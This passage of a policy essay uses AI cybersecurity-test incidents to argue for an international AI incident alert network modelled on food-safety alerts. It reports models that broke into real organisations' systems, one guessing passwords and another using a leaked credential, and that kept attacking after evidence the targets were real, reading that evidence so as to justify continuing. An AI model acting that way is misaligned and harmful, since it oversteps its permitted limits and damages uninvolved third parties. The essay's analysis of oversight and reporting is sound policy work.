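| Hazard | The environment was open to the internet by mistake, and models that had been told it was a simulation entered real systems | Good |
| Risk | Serious; probably an operational failure | Poor |
| Distribution | Three affected organisations (names restricted); Irregular's other clients unknown | Poor |
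| Measures | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and will contact Irregular and the affected organisations | Fair |
| Follow-up requested | United States: obtain Irregular's list of clients. All members: ask developers and testing bodies whether they use this environment, and have them check their connections and search old records. Reply within ten working days | Good |

An alert normally concerns a product on the market, and nobody could buy these versions of Claude, so a strict official would have classified the incidents under the less urgent category, "information for attention". A rule based on who can run the model would have led to the same classification, because only Anthropic and its contractor were running these versions. The category for a test incident has to depend on what the model can reach and who else may be using the same setup.

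**Product.** It is better to enter the test environment as the product and list the models as its components, because the danger came from combining a capable model without its filters, an instruction to attack, and an open connection. An alert that named only "Claude Opus 4.7" could lead a hospital to switch off a model that was safe for its purposes, since Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. However, the environment has no public version number, so another client could not easily tell whether it had the same one.

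AISI's test is even harder to record under a single product. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's model had left publicly visible. Two companies' models contributed to that event, and neither company would have seen all of it in its own records.

The risk entry would have been partly wrong. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

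Constantin defends the July view by arguing that a model behaving aggressively in what it understands to be an exercise is doing what the exercise required. This argument fits some of the models better than others. The internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, although in most reruns it kept going. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

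The correction matters to anyone who received the alert, because a testing body that had read "operational failure" would have checked its internet settings and considered the problem solved. But Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though AISI had made no mistake with its connection. Nestlé's first explanation, a single contaminated production line, misled food authorities in much the same way. The form should therefore separate what happened from why it happened, and mark the explanation as provisional.

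To record distribution, a food company lists the businesses that bought the product. The model incidents involve two lists, one of organisations that used the test environment and one of organisations that the models attacked. The attacked organisations had bought nothing and had no connection with Anthropic or Irregular.

The first list was more urgent, and it was not public. In early August, The Record asked Irregular whether any clients besides the known ones had the same problem. Irregular replied that its investigation was continuing and gave no details, though it had told Google days earlier that Google was affected. Food officials have a legal right to see a supplier's list of business customers. If the US regulator had the same right over test companies, it could have learned about Google before the end of July.

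**Measures.** There was nothing to withdraw or recall, so the usual boxes would be empty. Stopping the tests is also a measure, and the form could easily have a box for it. Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and contacted Irregular and the victims on the Monday. An official on call at the contact point could have asked Anthropic to call them at once.

Later facts would have gone into the same file as follow-ups:

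- OpenAI's case from 29 July, and Meta's and Google's from about the same time
- the January incident in August
- Anthropic's revised view of the cause in September
- the results of an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to which Anthropic has promised wide access

The hub can close the file only after an outside test of the correction, and the METR investigation would help it decide when to do so. Anthropic has set conditions that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without protections, and members could ask for evidence that the testers meet them.

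AISI's test had a different cause, so it would need its own notification. That notification would refer to the first file, since both involved Mythos 5. It would also have had a follow-up, because in October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project.

### Why the companies might not need regulators

News of the fault reached the developers without an alert network. OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to check its tests, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told its other clients. OpenAI heard five days after Anthropic's discovery. Anthropic took three of those days to contact Irregular, so a call on the Friday of the discovery could have cut the total to two days. RASFF's rules allow three days just to reach the regulators, who would then have to find the right people at each company.

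Engineers also know what to look for, whereas a regulator would have to ask them what the alert meant. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In their public accounts, they don't say whether they used it in July, and Anthropic's published advice to other laboratories was only to carry out similar reviews. OpenAI has since promised clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents in outside tests.

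All four developers are American, which further weakens the argument for an international network. A US authority with the power to demand Irregular's client list could have warned them all without telling a foreign government.

Direct contact works less well for people outside the group. A Chinese or French developer that used Irregular, or a government institute planning a similar test, would have depended on the company's willingness to call. AISI says that giving models internet access and turning off their filters had been common practice in such evaluations, so other institutes may have been running the same risk that week, but there is no public record of whether any were.

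Companies also serve the victims poorly. Anthropic could not at first reach one of the three organisations. A contact point in that organisation's country might have reached someone there within hours. The models could also look for targets anywhere, and the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 before it entered one. Anthropic has not said which countries the victims were in, so it is impossible to tell how much a foreign regulator could have helped.

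Google's silence is ambiguous evidence for a network. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had not disclosed the incidents because "the model acted appropriately". According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026), Google says that Gemini stopped each time it realised the target was real, that no damage was done, and that the affected organisations were told. If Irregular had already fixed the environment, the seven weeks of secrecy may have harmed nobody.

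But Google was judging only its model. Gemini had still entered three companies' systems without permission, in one case by guessing passwords until it got in. The useful fact for other regulators was that the same supplier's fault had affected a fourth developer. A company deciding whether to report an event will ask whether its own product behaved well, while a regulator needs to know whether the cause exists elsewhere. The unauthorised entry should trigger the duty to notify, whatever the model did next.

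A threshold of confirmed entry into someone else's system would also keep the number of alerts manageable, since it would have produced four reports from Anthropic in eight months. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million records with possible signs of internet access, but only the four known incidents among them were serious. A duty to report every unexpected connection would quickly overwhelm the network.

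The objection about products is stronger. RASFF deals with things that people buy, and a test that goes wrong is more like an accident at a laboratory. The nuclear notification convention is a closer parallel, since it applies when an accident at a facility may affect another country, whether or not the facility sells anything. An AI network could cover both with two forms, one for faults in models that people use and one for accidents during development and testing. The second form would record what the model reached, which outsiders it affected and who else uses the same setup, and would omit the boxes for sales and recalls.

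Warnings about such accidents should also go out in a different order. A food company tells its authority, which then spreads the alert, but in July the people who could act fastest were Irregular's other clients. A developer that finds a fault in a shared test environment should have to call the company that runs it the same day, and that company should have to call all its clients within 24 hours and give its regulator a list of them. The regulator could then check that the calls were made and use the network to reach clients and victims abroad.
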